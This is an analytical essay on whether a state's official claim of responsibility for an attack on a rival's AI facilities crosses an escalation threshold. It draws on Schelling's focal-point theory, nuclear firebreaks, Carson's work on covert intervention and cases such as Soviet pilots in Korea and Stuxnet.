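# Acknowledged Force as an Escalation Threshold in Attacks on AI Facilities

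## What it means to acknowledge an attack

An attack is acknowledged when the attacking government publicly accepts responsibility for it. States also carry out many unacknowledged attacks, which they deny or refuse to discuss, whether or not others know who was responsible. Most of what scholars know about the difference comes from proxy wars, sabotage and computer break-ins. States now face the same choice when they attack AI facilities, meaning data centres, their power supplies, and other sites needed to train or run advanced AI. Belligerents attacked data centres in the wars of 2026, and a 2025 proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would have states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

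Suppose one state disables a rival's largest data centre. The attacking government may say nothing, or its president may appear on television the same evening, name the target and give the reason. The rival loses the same servers and needs the same time to replace them in either case, so any difference in its reaction would come from the acknowledgement rather than the damage.

Governments react to more than damage. Forrest Morgan and four colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, point out in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) that the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 caused more death and destruction than the atomic bomb on Hiroshima that August. Leaders on both sides nonetheless saw Hiroshima as the start of a new phase of the war. The weapon set that attack apart, and it is much less obvious that an announcement can do the same.

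### Limited war, escalation and firebreaks

A limited war is a conflict in which each side holds back means it could use, expecting the other to do the same. Korea is the usual example. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose theory of such limits shaped the field, listed what each side refrained from doing there. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* reproduces the passage. The United States did not bomb across the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China, and used no nuclear weapons. Its enemies did not bomb the vital area around Pusan in South Korea or the American bases in Japan, and apart from some fire from shore batteries they did not attack American ships. Nearly every war has limits of some kind, according to RAND. Even in the Second World War, most belligerents generally respected neutral territory, spared certain types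 of target and kept some weapons out of use.

Escalation is an increase in the scope or intensity of a conflict that crosses a line at least one side regards as significant. The line is the important part of the definition because violence can grow a great deal without crossing one. Germany escalated when it introduced poison gas in the First World War. When the Allies responded with gas, neither side thought that much had changed, because Germany had already crossed that line. American submarines went from sinking very little Japanese shipping to wrecking Japan's economy, but no single sinking changed the terms of the war.

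A threshold is salient if it stands out to both sides as a place to stop, so that crossing it changes what each expects next. An international border is a clear example. RAND stresses that thresholds exist in the minds of the people who observe them, so one side may overlook a threshold that the other takes very seriously. During NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defence target because the missiles suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the choice as a major escalation. A threshold does not have to involve force, and at least in principle a statement alone can be one. China's government is so sensitive to the prospect of a Taiwanese declaration of independence that other governments also treat such a declaration as a threshold.

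It is not clear where an official claim of an attack belongs among the known kinds of threshold. Schneider (2019), in *Thresholds in Cyberspace*, a set of slides from Stanford's Hoover Institution, sorts thresholds by means (nuclear or chemical weapons, unmanned versus manned systems), by effects (harm to civilians, invasion, the spread of war to another country) and by law (a declaration of war, the breach of an arms control treaty). A claim changes neither the means nor the effects of a strike, and is probably closest to the declaration of war. Schneider does count overt action among the things that make a threshold strong. But she also groups covert military strikes with limited operations against military targets and with shows of force, which must be visible to work, so she does not treat secrecy alone as a separate level of escalation.

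In forestry, a firebreak is a strip of cleared ground where a fire runs out of fuel. Strategists use the word for a salient threshold wide and clear enough that they expect it to stop escalation, and they nearly always mean the gap between conventional and nuclear weapons. *Nuclear-Conventional "Firebreaks"* (2013), a slide deck from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, calls a firebreak wide when a country's leaders are highly reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Its width therefore depends on leaders' attitudes, which can change.

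Bernard Brodie doubted the firebreak theory, which he described in *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, a RAND memorandum of the 1960s, as the belief that strictly observing the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons is the only practicable way to prevent escalation. He thought the theory neglected the enemy's intentions, and that using or threatening nuclear weapons on the battlefield was at least as likely to check the spread of fighting as to promote it. Even the line between nuclear and conventional weapons is sometimes unclear. Cold War planners worried that an army might at first mistake a very powerful conventional explosive for a small nuclear one, and some governments might not think a nuclear detonation in space, aimed at satellites, fully crosses the line.

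### Four things that "covert" runs together

Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, argue that visibility and acknowledgement are separate, because everybody may be able to see who is behind an operation that its sponsor never admits. Ordinary usage blurs the two by treating every attack as either "covert" or "open", and official American definitions have encouraged this. In 1948 the US National Security Council described covert operations as ones in which American responsibility would be hidden from outsiders, and which the government could plausibly deny if they were discovered.

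British officials had reached much the same view by 1964, when they were running secret wars in Yemen and Indonesia. They called an operation "untraceable" if nobody could prove Britain's involvement and, ideally, nobody would even suspect it. They called it "deniable" if the evidence might well point to Britain but the government judged that it could still deny involvement in the House of Commons or at the United Nations. Deniability in this sense is a political judgement, and a government can still deny an operation that is no longer secret.

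The American military calls an operation clandestine if it conceals its planning and execution, and covert if it conceals who ordered it. *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (Poznansky and Perkoski, 2016) applies this distinction to hacking. Hackers have little choice but to work clandestinely, because a victim with advance warning would repair the weakness they plan to exploit. Whether to admit responsibility afterwards is a political decision. A surprise air raid that the attacker's defence minister announces hours later is clandestine but not covert.

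Taken apart in this way, the single word "covert" covers four separate facts about an attack, and well-known cases differ on them.

| Case | Can outsiders see that it was an attack? | Does the victim know who did it? | Does the public know who did it? | Has the attacking government admitted it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, before its discovery in 2010 | No | No | No | No |
| Nord Stream pipelines, first months after the explosions of September 2022 | Yes | Not for certain | No | No |
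| Soviet airmen in the Korean War | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Stuxnet, since its exposure | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| NATO's air war against Serbia, 1999 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An attack is visible if outsiders can tell from its effects that it was an attack, whether or not anyone claims it. Kinetic attacks, which use physical force such as a missile, drone or bomb, are nearly always visible, but sabotage may not be. Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged the centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz in Iran by driving them at harmful speeds. It sent normal readings to the control room, so for a time the failures could pass for ordinary breakdowns. Sabotage at a data centre could also be mistaken for an accident, since cooling systems sometimes fail and backup batteries sometimes catch fire on their own.

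Attribution is the judgement, by the victim or by others, of who carried out an attack. It can come long after the attack becomes visible. The Nord Stream explosions under the Baltic Sea were plainly sabotage, yet for months no investigating government named a culprit. A victim may also know who attacked it without saying so publicly. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), a set of reviews of a book by the political scientist Austin Carson, recounts how the Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 personnel to fly and man anti-aircraft defences in the Korean War. They took part in every major air battle from late 1950 until the spring of 1953, and Soviet records credit them with shooting down 1,097 enemy aircraft. American intelligence soon detected them, but Washington kept the discovery secret even though American aircrews were under attack. A victim may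 even joke privately with its attackers about what it knows. According to Cormac and Aldrich, President Nasser of Egypt sent a Christmas card to the people running the British operation in Yemen, which targeted his interests.

Acknowledgement is the hardest of the four to define. Current and former American officials, speaking anonymously, have said that the United States was responsible for Stuxnet, and Poznansky and Perkoski describe this as acknowledging it. By the stricter test of a public statement from the government itself, Stuxnet is still an open secret rather than an acknowledged attack, because neither the United States nor Israel, its reputed partner, has officially claimed it.

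Many statements fall between a denial and a claim of responsibility. Joseph Brown and Tanisha Fazal, in *#SorryNotSorry* (2021), find that states accused of cyber operations typically neither confirm nor deny them. They refuse to comment or issue what the article calls non-denial denials, which leave open the possibility that they were involved. The United States at one time kept its drone programme in Yemen classified while unnamed officials gave the press a controlled account of it. China sent regular troops into Korea on a massive scale and called them volunteers. These governments were not hiding very much, but none had made the plain official statement that an acknowledged attack requires.

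### Who can change an attack's status

An attack's status can change long after the impact, and the attacker is not the only one who can change it.

An attacker can acknowledge an attack by claiming responsibility for it. Poznansky and Perkoski distinguish public claims from private ones, in which the attacker leaves a recognisable signature or quietly tells the victim. The claim may also come late. Israel bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria in 2007 and officially admitted it in 2018. Vladimir Putin conceded Russian involvement in Ukraine only after the operations that began there in 2014 had ended, and then distinguished regular soldiers from covert operatives.

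The victim of an attack can publicly accuse the attacker, but often prefers not to. Kuehn (2023), writing for the research organisation ORF America, treats public attribution as a political tool that states use when it suits their aims, and may choose not to use even when they have good evidence. A victim can also deny that an attack happened and blame the damage on, for example, a faulty transformer. Outsiders cannot reliably tell whether a government does not know who attacked it or is pretending not to know. Any count of unacknowledged attacks therefore includes only those that somebody chose to reveal or failed to conceal.

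Third parties can expose an attack against the wishes of both sides. A small security company in Belarus first identified Stuxnet, and American newspapers reported that the CIA was training Cuban exiles in Florida and Guatemala before the exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. But as Florian Egloff and Max Smeets (2021) note in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, making information public has political effects only when people collectively recognise that it is public and make a political issue of it.

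Accusers and journalists can convince the victim and the public that a government carried out an attack, but only that government can acknowledge it. A front group's claim of responsibility is not an acknowledgment by the government behind it. In 2014, hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace broke into Sony Pictures, issued demands and publicly took credit, while North Korea, the government that most observers suspected, denied any involvement.

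Does a government's first open claim of an attack cross a qualitative threshold, changing what both sides expect afterwards even if the weapon, the damage and the public's knowledge are the same as they would have been without it? Few cases isolate the effect of the claim. A government that publicly claims an attack may already have decided that it can accept a wider war, and that decision could explain both the claim and the fighting that follows. Jessica Weeks raises a related problem about covert intervention in the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable. Carson argues that the risk of escalation leads leaders to choose secrecy, but Weeks argues that leaders' own earlier decisions help create that risk.

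If the first acknowledged strike on a rival's AI facility crosses an escalation threshold, later ones might too, or each strike might lead both sides to expect less escalation from the next.

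## How a conspicuous line can limit a war

Governments at war rarely negotiate the limits of the fighting. They may have no safe channel, neither trusts the other's word, and the side that proposes a limit can look too eager to stop. Some see an advantage in refusing to talk, since an enemy who believes that a war could not stay limited has more reason not to start one. Wars still have limits, and much of the later writing on escalation starts from Schelling's explanation in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In tacit bargaining, two sides reach a shared limit through actions and restraint, without an explicit agreement, which is possible if one stopping place stands out so clearly that each expects the other to stop there too.

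Schelling's simplest case is a man who loses his wife in a department store when they have not agreed where to meet. Guessing where she would like to wait helps him little, because she will go wherever she thinks he will go. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious. Such a place is a focal point, an outcome people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to notice it.

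Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on a few dozen people, a sample he called unscientific. When he asked them to name heads or tails and match a partner, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. When he asked where and when they would meet a stranger in New York with nothing arranged beforehand, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He suspected that the station was obvious partly because his subjects lived in New Haven, so a focal point depends on who is looking for it. Being unique also helps. One of his maps showed many crossroads but only one house. Eleven people chose the house and so met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

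### What a conspicuous place is worth

Suppose two states at war each separately choose one of three places to stop, a river, a road or a ridge. If they choose the same place, the fighting settles there and each receives a payoff of 3. If they choose different places, they clash and each receives 0. When nothing distinguishes the three places, each state is equally likely to choose any of them, so they match one time in three and each has an expected payoff of 1.

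Now suppose the river stands out, so each state chooses it with probability 0.8 and the road and the ridge with probability 0.1 each. The chance of a match is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, and each state's expected payoff is 3 × 0.66 = 1.98. The river is no better to hold than the road or the ridge, so it is worth more only because both states notice it.

Two calculating states would do even better. If one expects the other to choose the river with probability 0.8, its expected payoff is 2.4 from always choosing the river and 0.3 from either alternative. The other state can reason the same way, so both choose the river and receive the full 3. When their interests are identical, even a slight tendency to choose one place is enough for them to coordinate there, provided both know about it.

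Enemies rarely have identical interests. Here, State A prefers to stop at the river and State B at the ridge. Each state gets 4 if both stop at its preferred place, and 2 if both stop at the same place anywhere else.

| How the states choose | Chance of a match | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same interests, choosing evenly | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same interests, river stands out | 66% | 1.98 | 1.98 |
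| Different favourites, each insists on its own | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Different favourites, choosing evenly | 33% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Different favourites, river stands out | 66% | 2.60 | 1.34 |

State B gains less from the river than A does, but more than it would if no place stood out. If B expects A to choose the river with probability 0.8 and the ridge with probability 0.1, going to the river is worth 1.6 to B and holding out for the ridge is worth 0.4, so B accepts the river. B would hold out only if it thought A was more than half as likely to choose the ridge as the river. The favoured place therefore now has to stand out by a wide margin, not just slightly. B also now has a reason to make the river less obvious or the ridge more so.

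Schelling's results show how much divided interests can reduce coordination. When his subjects only wanted to match each other's choice of heads or tails, two of them taken at random would have matched about three times in four. In another version, a match on heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, and a match on tails reversed the prizes. Of the 22 players who stood to gain more from heads, 16 chose it, and so did 15 of the 22 who stood to gain more from tails. Pairs from those two groups would match about 58 per cent of the time, not much better than tossing coins. The players who preferred heads would average about $1.66, and the others about $1.25, no more than if everyone had chosen at random.

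Players coordinated better when the convention was stronger. In one game, three players had to write the letters A, B and C in the same order, and the player whose letter came last got the smallest prize. Fourteen of the 16 people who held the letter C still wrote ABC. In another game, two commanders each had to draw the line their troops would occupy on a map, knowing that any overlap or gap would mean a fight. Of the 43 players, 28 drew the line exactly along the river, and the other 15 drew 14 different lines.

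A statement can also create a focal point, even if nobody agrees to it. Schelling had one player propose the letter R, the best letter for that player, just before the organiser banned further communication. Eight of the nine players who received this proposal then chose R, because there was no other proposal. A government that announces where it will stop may have the same effect on an enemy that refuses to answer, as long as the enemy has clearly heard the announcement.

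### Why "some gas" would not have held

Neither side used poison gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. The belligerents could have settled on another rule, such as allowing gas only against soldiers, only by the defender, or only after a warning, and Schelling thought several of these might have been fairer. But enemies cannot agree without talking on how close to a village a soldier can be and still be a permitted target, or on who counts as the defender in a counter-attack. "No gas" needs no such definitions, and each side could guess that the other would guess it.

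A limit that is only a matter of degree is also weak because neither side has a reason to expect the other to stop there rather than a little further on. Schelling illustrated this with haggling. Someone who has demanded 60 per cent and falls back to 50 can plausibly stop there, but if he falls back to 49, the other party will assume that he is going to keep sliding. Similarly, retreating troops can make a stand at a river without either side expecting a further retreat, but if they stop a mile behind it, there is no obvious reason why they would not go back another mile. A line therefore needs to be qualitative and discontinuous.

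A discontinuous line also makes a crossing hard to miss. Anne-Marie Slaughter's introduction to Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) retells his story of a child whose parent forbids him to go into the water. The child puts his feet in and says he is not really in the water. Once the parent allows this, there is no clear point at which to punish him, and soon the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight.

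The American government used a qualitative limit when it helped the French in Indochina in the early 1950s, sending equipment but no troops. A government can show that it is sending no troops much more easily than it can show that it will send only a few, so the distinction can matter even if, as an economist could argue, equipment and manpower are interchangeable.

Richard Smoke built this idea into the definition of escalation itself. His book *War: Controlling Escalation* (1977) uses the word "saliency" for a salient threshold, and Kirkus Reviews quotes his definition of escalation as an action that "crosses a saliency which defines the current limits of a war". Smoke added a second condition, that the actor cannot know the full consequences, including whether its action and the enemy's reaction will together lead someone to cross more saliencies. This condition is useful because a government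 can see the line it is crossing and still have little idea where the next one is. The Japanese defence institute NIDS (2016) describes limited war as the static term and escalation as the dynamic one. Escalation happens when a limit that had held until then is broken.

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, is best known for a ladder of 44 steps from a diplomatic quarrel to all-out nuclear war, which he published in 1965. RAND notes that more than half of the steps involve some use of nuclear weapons. Kahn sorted the steps into groups and put the thresholds between the groups, which makes the ladder easier to reconcile with Schelling's view that enemies could recognise only a few limits. Baloogan Campaign wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* lists seven groups, and the lines between them include the first use of nuclear weapons, attacks on the superpowers' own territory and attacks on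 cities. Within a group, a conflict can become more intense without changing its character. Kahn placed official statements low on the ladder. Prospect describes the lowest group, which is below the first threshold, as diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations.

### Korea and the nuclear firebreak

The Korean War is the standard case because both sides fought ferociously but kept to their limits on territory and weapons. Isegoria's extracts from *Arms and Influence* compare the war's density of fire and manpower with that of the two world wars.

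Geography helped limit the Korean War. Water surrounded the battlefield on most sides, and a river marked most of the northern border. Within the peninsula, armies had two obvious places to stop, the 38th parallel and the narrow "waist" farther north. The waist offered a shorter line to defend, and Schelling thought an army could also advance to it without seeming intent on going farther, or fall back to it without seeming ready to give up more. The parallel had no military merit, but it was a line of latitude that appeared on everybody's map.

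The political scientist Morton Halperin called his 1963 study *The limiting process in the Korean war*, and "process" is a useful word because the two sides had no set list of limits when the war began in June 1950. Some limits took hold only as the months passed and each side saw what the other was leaving alone.

The limit on weapons has mattered most since. In the 1950s many people argued that a small nuclear weapon was just another kind of artillery, and that a line between two explosives of similar power made no sense. Schelling agreed that the weapons were similar but argued that the line still mattered. He pointed out that the ground was much the same on both sides of the border between Iran and the Soviet Union, yet everyone knew that an army crossing it would change a war. No court obliged the Soviet government to treat a small incursion as a new kind of war, but by letting one pass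 it would have seemed to accept that its territory was open to attack, with no obvious place farther in where the attack would stop. Schelling thought that a government's response to a crossing depends heavily on what it would concede by not responding.

The nuclear line gets its authority from expectations in the same way. Leaders on each side hesitate to use nuclear weapons partly because they expect the other side to hesitate, and because they expect a war to become much more dangerous once somebody uses them. These expectations have grown stronger with time. President Eisenhower's administration officially described nuclear weapons as conventional. When a reporter asked President Johnson in 1964 whether the United States might use them in Vietnam, he replied, "There is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon", and cited the nineteen years in which no nation had used one against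 another. In a new preface written in early 2008, Schelling counted five or six wars in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them, including the Soviet Union's losing war in Afghanistan.

Governments can deliberately strengthen or weaken such a line. In 1960 Schelling suggested that if the American government wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons, it should first make them seem ordinary, for example by using nuclear explosives to move earth on construction projects. If it wanted to keep the line, he suggested, it should pursue a ban on nuclear tests, and even a long discussion of a ban would help. He also warned that using nuclear weapons once in a limited war might destroy most of the line's force in the next one.

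### How much the theory explains

A line is easy to call focal once the fighting has stopped there. Korea had at least three conspicuous lines: the parallel, the waist and the Yalu. The North Korean army crossed the parallel in June 1950, the American-led forces crossed it in the other direction that autumn, and armies crossed the waist both ways. The front settled close to the parallel, but the theory would have explained a front at the waist just as well.

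Schelling claimed less than this objection supposes. He wrote that his analysis gave no strong new sense of how likely two enemies are to find a limit, and that the limits kept in Korea and the non-use of gas were better evidence on that point. The analysis offered a better idea of where to look for a limit. The theory rules out most possible limits, since it gives no reason for two armies to stop 17 miles south of the waist, or for two governments to settle on a maximum bomb size. It can also be tested in advance. Schelling proposed asking people to write down, separately and for a prize, a limit on the use of nuclear weapons that would match everyone else's. He predicted that only simple, all-or-nothing limits would be widely chosen. He reported no results, but anyone could run the exercise for any proposed threshold, preferably with people from both countries concerned.

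Schelling's experiments also show how easily a focal point can move. Two players with incomes of $100 and $150 had to agree on how to share a tax of $25, and most settled on $10 and $15, in proportion to their incomes. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most players switched to an equal split. Historians who explain a war's limits know which details turned out to matter, but the leaders at the time faced all of them at once without that knowledge.

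States may also have held back for reasons other than the line itself. Costlow (2025), in *Opportunistic Aggression in the Past and Lessons for Today*, attributes American restraint in Korea to fear of a wider war that the country could not sustain politically or militarily. Truman wrote in his diary on 30 June 1950 that he must take care not to cause a general war in Asia, and China and the Soviet Union had signed a defence treaty that February. Armies may have had another reason not to use gas, too. An anonymous commenter on Isegoria's post argues that gas shells were of little use to a Second World War artillery commander, who would nearly always have preferred ordinary explosive. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but the point is fair, because we can learn little about the strength of a rule against a weapon if few commanders wanted to use it.

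These explanations are partly compatible with Schelling's. Fear of a wider war gives each government a reason to stop somewhere, but it doesn't explain why both stop at the same place. However, if Truman would have refused to bomb China wherever the border ran, his refusal is weak evidence that the border's location mattered, and the Korean limits fit Schelling's theory without being a strong test of it.

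China's entry into the war is a more awkward case, because the two sides seem to have seen different lines. In early October 1950 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, warned through the Indian ambassador that China would act if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. Washington discounted the warning, and the troops crossed within days. In Isegoria's extracts, however, Schelling finds no single incident or sudden change in American conduct that released China from an obligation to stay out, and thinks that China acted mainly to stop the Americans from conquering all of Korea. On either reading the parallel failed as a shared limit that autumn, because either the Americans did not take a sincere warning about it seriously or the line was not why China intervened.

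The same thing happened in Laos and Cambodia. North Vietnamese forces made extensive use of both neutral countries before American forces launched major operations there, yet according to RAND many people, including Americans, saw only the American operations as a significant escalation. A defender of Schelling could reply that a focal point is by definition something both sides notice, so a line that only one side sees was never focal. This reply preserves the definition but makes it less useful, because governments often have to cross a line to find out whether both sides recognize it. RAND adds that leaders may not know how they would react to an attack until it happens. If they don't know, an enemy cannot discover their threshold by spying.

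A line can also be clear to both sides and still seem worth crossing to one of them. Germany knew that unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917 would be a major step, but it hoped to win the war before anyone could punish it. Britain fought on, and the United States joined the Allies far sooner than Germany had expected.

The river game leaves this temptation out, because a state that goes past the agreed place gets nothing. Suppose instead that the two states have settled at the river and each gains 3 a month. A state that crosses while the other stays put gets 5 that month. After that the river no longer restrains either state, and because no other place stands out, each can expect only 1 a month. Let *p* be the chance that the war lasts another month. Staying at the river is worth 3/(1 − *p*) in total, and crossing is worth 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*), so staying is at least as good when *p* is one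 half or more. If a second conspicuous line lies beyond the river, the states can expect about 2 a month after a crossing, and *p* must be at least two thirds for staying to be as good as crossing.

The numbers are arbitrary, but they illustrate two things that weaken a line. One is the belief that the war will soon be over, as Germany hoped in 1917. The other is a good fallback limit. Schelling made this second point when he wrote that a limit gains authority from each side's doubt that they could find another if it broke. Building several firebreaks one behind another therefore has a drawback, because with each new line, a side loses a little less by crossing the one in front of it.

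This reasoning assumes that leaders act rationally. Arms Control Wonk (2009) criticizes the Cold War literature on escalation, with Kahn as its chief example, for relying heavily on rational choice, when leaders might seldom choose rationally after someone had used a nuclear weapon. This is probably less of a problem for simple lines than for elaborate ones, because a frightened and badly informed cabinet can still tell whether a nuclear weapon has gone off, but may not be able to tell that the enemy has moved up one step within one of Kahn's groups.

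### What makes a line hold

The theory and its difficulties suggest seven conditions. The nuclear firebreak meets most of them, and few other lines do.

1. Both sides can tell when somebody has crossed the line, and each knows that the other can tell. The Soviet airmen in Korea were a partial exception, since Washington could see them and chose not to say so.
2. The line is all or nothing. If one side can cross it a little, the other will struggle to say which step was the crossing.
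3. No other line nearby is equally conspicuous. Two candidates can be worse than one, as the people who chose a crossroads found.
4. Leaders on both sides attached importance to the line before the crisis began, preferably because earlier wars had respected it.
5. The side that the line disadvantages would still rather keep it than have no limit.
6. A government that let a crossing pass would visibly concede something that it cares about, so both sides expect it to respond.
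7. Neither side believes that crossing would end the contest quickly, or that another safe stopping place lies just beyond.

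## What an official claim changes

An official claim of an attack does no physical damage, and the victim's intelligence service often learns nothing new from it. If the claim is an escalation threshold, that must be because it changes both what people know about each other's knowledge and what a government can still pretend.

### From private knowledge to common knowledge

Suppose a drone burns out the substation that powers a data centre. Within a day the victim's intelligence service identifies the attacker, who suspects it has been identified but cannot be sure. A friendly general tells the leader of the opposition. Newspapers name the likely culprit, and most voters believe them. Nearly everyone knows who did it, but each is unsure what the others know. Then the attacker's president claims the strike on television. Viewers learn who did it and that everyone else has heard the same thing.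 The fact is now common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

An official claim matters to people who will act only if others do too. Suppose two party leaders in the victim country would both like to demand retaliation. Each gains 2 if they both demand it, loses 3 by demanding it alone and looking reckless, and gets 0 by staying quiet. Both have seen the evidence, but each thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other has. Even if the other leader would certainly speak after seeing it, the expected payoff from speaking is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so both stay quiet.

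Telling one leader that the other has seen the evidence may not help. If she thinks there is an even chance that her colleague still doubts whether she has seen it, she must expect a doubtful colleague to stay quiet, so speaking is again worth at most −0.5 to her. The same doubt can arise at every further level of what each knows about the other's knowledge. A public claim removes the doubt at every level, and each leader then gains 2 by speaking if the other does too. Both may still stay quiet, because neither wants to speak alone, but the claim gives them an obvious moment to speak together.

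A claim also means the victim's government can no longer pretend not to know who attacked. Until the attacker makes one, the government can call a fire at the facility an accident, say it is still investigating, or retaliate quietly months later. Voters may suspect it knows more than it admits, but they can't prove it. After the claim, they will take any silence as a decision to do nothing. Whether the government then retaliates depends on many other factors.

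The common-knowledge account has a weakness. If a story has led every news bulletin for a month, everybody already knows that everybody has heard it, even without an official claim. The political scientist Dan Reiter, in the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, asks why the "fig leaf of public denial" should matter when everyone knows what is going on. Part of the answer is that an open secret often isn't common knowledge in the strict sense, because some people believe the denial and the rest know that they do. But I doubt that this is the whole answer, because a claim does more than inform people.

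A government that announces it bombed a substation also challenges the victim to respond, because it has chosen to let the victim and the victim's voters hear it say so. A newspaper report naming the attacker does not pose that challenge. Admitting an attack can have legal effects too. Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, cites the legal scholar Alexandra Perina's argument that acts a state refuses to admit cannot count as evidence of the state practice that forms customary international law. Other governments can cite an admitted strike as a precedent, including against the state that carried it out.

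### Why enemies keep each other's secrets

Carson (2018), in *Secret Wars*, starts from the finding that other major powers almost always detect a covert intervention in a foreign war. Hiding from the enemy therefore cannot be the main reason for staying covert, and it cannot explain why an enemy that detects an intervention often keeps it secret. If a government wanted only to achieve surprise or to avoid resistance from voters who opposed the war, its enemy would have a strong reason to expose the intervention.

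Carson argues that both sides want to keep the war limited and that publicity makes this harder. Once the public learns of an intervention, hawkish voters and politicians may demand retaliation that their leaders would rather avoid. Secrecy shields leaders on both sides from that pressure. A government that intervenes covertly also shows its rival that it cares enough to fight but wants to avoid an open challenge.

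In *Secret Wars*, a review of the book of the same name, Shulsky (2019) points out that the rival has reason to believe this message because sending it puts the covert intervener at a disadvantage. The intervener has to limit the size of its force and the weapons it uses, its supplies are harder to organise, and it gets no public credit for standing by an ally. A government determined to win by any means would be unlikely to accept those handicaps. A rival that detects the intervention and says nothing also makes a sacrifice, because it gives up a propaganda victory. In *Austin Carson* (2019), an interview with E-International Relations, Carson adds that exposing a breach of well-known limits suggests that the exposing government cares little about those limits.

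Carson calls this mutual silence "collusion", although it is mostly tacit. He compares limited war to theatre, as the sociologist Erving Goffman did with social life. The domestic public is the audience, and the enemy is a fellow performer who can see what happens backstage. Carson traces the practice to the First World War, when leaders saw how easily a regional war could spread. Aircraft and submarines later made it easier to use force anonymously.

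### Soviet pilots over Korea

Carson first made the argument about the Korean War, in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), and Korea is still his main case. On 1 November 1950, swept-wing jets surprised United Nations aircraft over the Yalu. American aircraft had dominated the sky until then. The Washington Times (2003), reviewing Xiaoming Zhang's history of the air war, reports that the pilots were Russian. The Soviet air force had painted Chinese or North Korean markings on their aircraft and kept them away from the front line and the open sea, where the enemy might have captured a downed pilot.

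American intelligence soon knew that Soviet forces were fighting in the Korean War. Winter-Levy quotes memos from late 1951 and early 1952 that described the fighting over North Korea as a "de facto air war" between United Nations and Soviet forces. The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were physically involved in the war and were flying more than 150 aircraft on daily combat missions. Other declassified records show that American policymakers had foreseen casualties from covertly deployed Chinese and Soviet forces, and then tracked them. So doubt about who was responsible cannot explain Washington's silence.

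The Soviet Union's role stayed secret for decades after the war. The US Air Force's official history, published in 1983, still suggested that the pilots were Chinese. Declassified American documents and interviews with elderly Soviet veterans revealed the truth after the Cold War. Carson said on a University of Chicago podcast that the two governments never explicitly agreed to keep quiet. The Soviet Union hid its role, and the United States had its own reasons for not revealing it.

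According to Carson, the main reason was fear of a wider war. If Americans had learned that Soviet pilots were killing their airmen, many would have demanded action against the Soviet Union, which by then had nuclear weapons. Moscow's efforts to hide its pilots suggested that it did not want such a war either.

Other motives would have produced the same silence. Shulsky argues that a government shows its weakness when it complains about an intervention and then does little about it. News of a wider conflict might also have frightened Americans into opposing the war, the opposite of the reaction Carson emphasises. *Covert Action Reconsidered*, an essay in the CIA's journal, suggests that governments also keep secrets to preserve the legitimacy they need to build international coalitions, and the United States was leading one in Korea. The intelligence memos estimating the number of Russian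 pilots are excellent evidence of what Washington knew, but they do not show which of these fears kept it quiet.

Korea is also a limited test of acknowledgement because the American public did not know that Soviet pilots were fighting there. Two nuclear powers fought each other in the air for more than two years without a general war, but we can't infer from this what an official admission would have added if Americans had already been reading about the Russians in their newspapers.

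### Sixteen interventions in four wars

*Secret Wars* examines four wars in detail: the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Vietnam and the war in Afghanistan that began with the Soviet invasion. Several outside powers intervened in each, for a total of 16 interventions. The political scientist John Schuessler reports in the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable that Carson's theory is right about both what governments did and why in 12 of them.

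The cases vary widely. In Spain, Nazi Germany tracked the Soviet Union's covert involvement and adjusted its own to avoid strengthening hawks in France and Britain. In Southeast Asia, President Johnson fought openly in Vietnam and covertly in Laos. American aid to the Afghan resistance in the 1980s was an open secret, widely covered in the press. The book's conclusion adds a short study, which it calls preliminary, of Iran's covert supply of weapons during the American occupation of Iraq. Carson says in the interview that the United States kept quiet about Iran's role for a time.

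Twelve out of 16 is a good result, but the cases are not independent, because governments intervening in the same war watched and reacted to one another. The evidence is also uneven. Reiter warns that records tend to be thinner for newer and smaller interventions and for those by authoritarian governments. Half a century after the Vietnam War, historians still had no official account of what Soviet troops did there.

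Carson says his theory applies to sustained covert campaigns by outside powers in a war that might spread, and that governments often have other reasons for keeping isolated raids and peacetime operations secret. A single strike on a rival's data centre in peacetime would therefore fall outside the theory. He also concedes that collusion may lead governments to intervene more often, because intervening is less risky when they expect a rival to keep quiet.

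### When the secrecy is thin

Many covert operations are much less secret than the Soviet air war. Cormac and Aldrich call these operations "implausibly deniable" because outsiders can see who is responsible but the government will not say so. During the Cold War, some "secret armies" had as many as 40,000 people. President Reagan hinted openly at American help for the Afghan resistance, and senators toured the border to see it.

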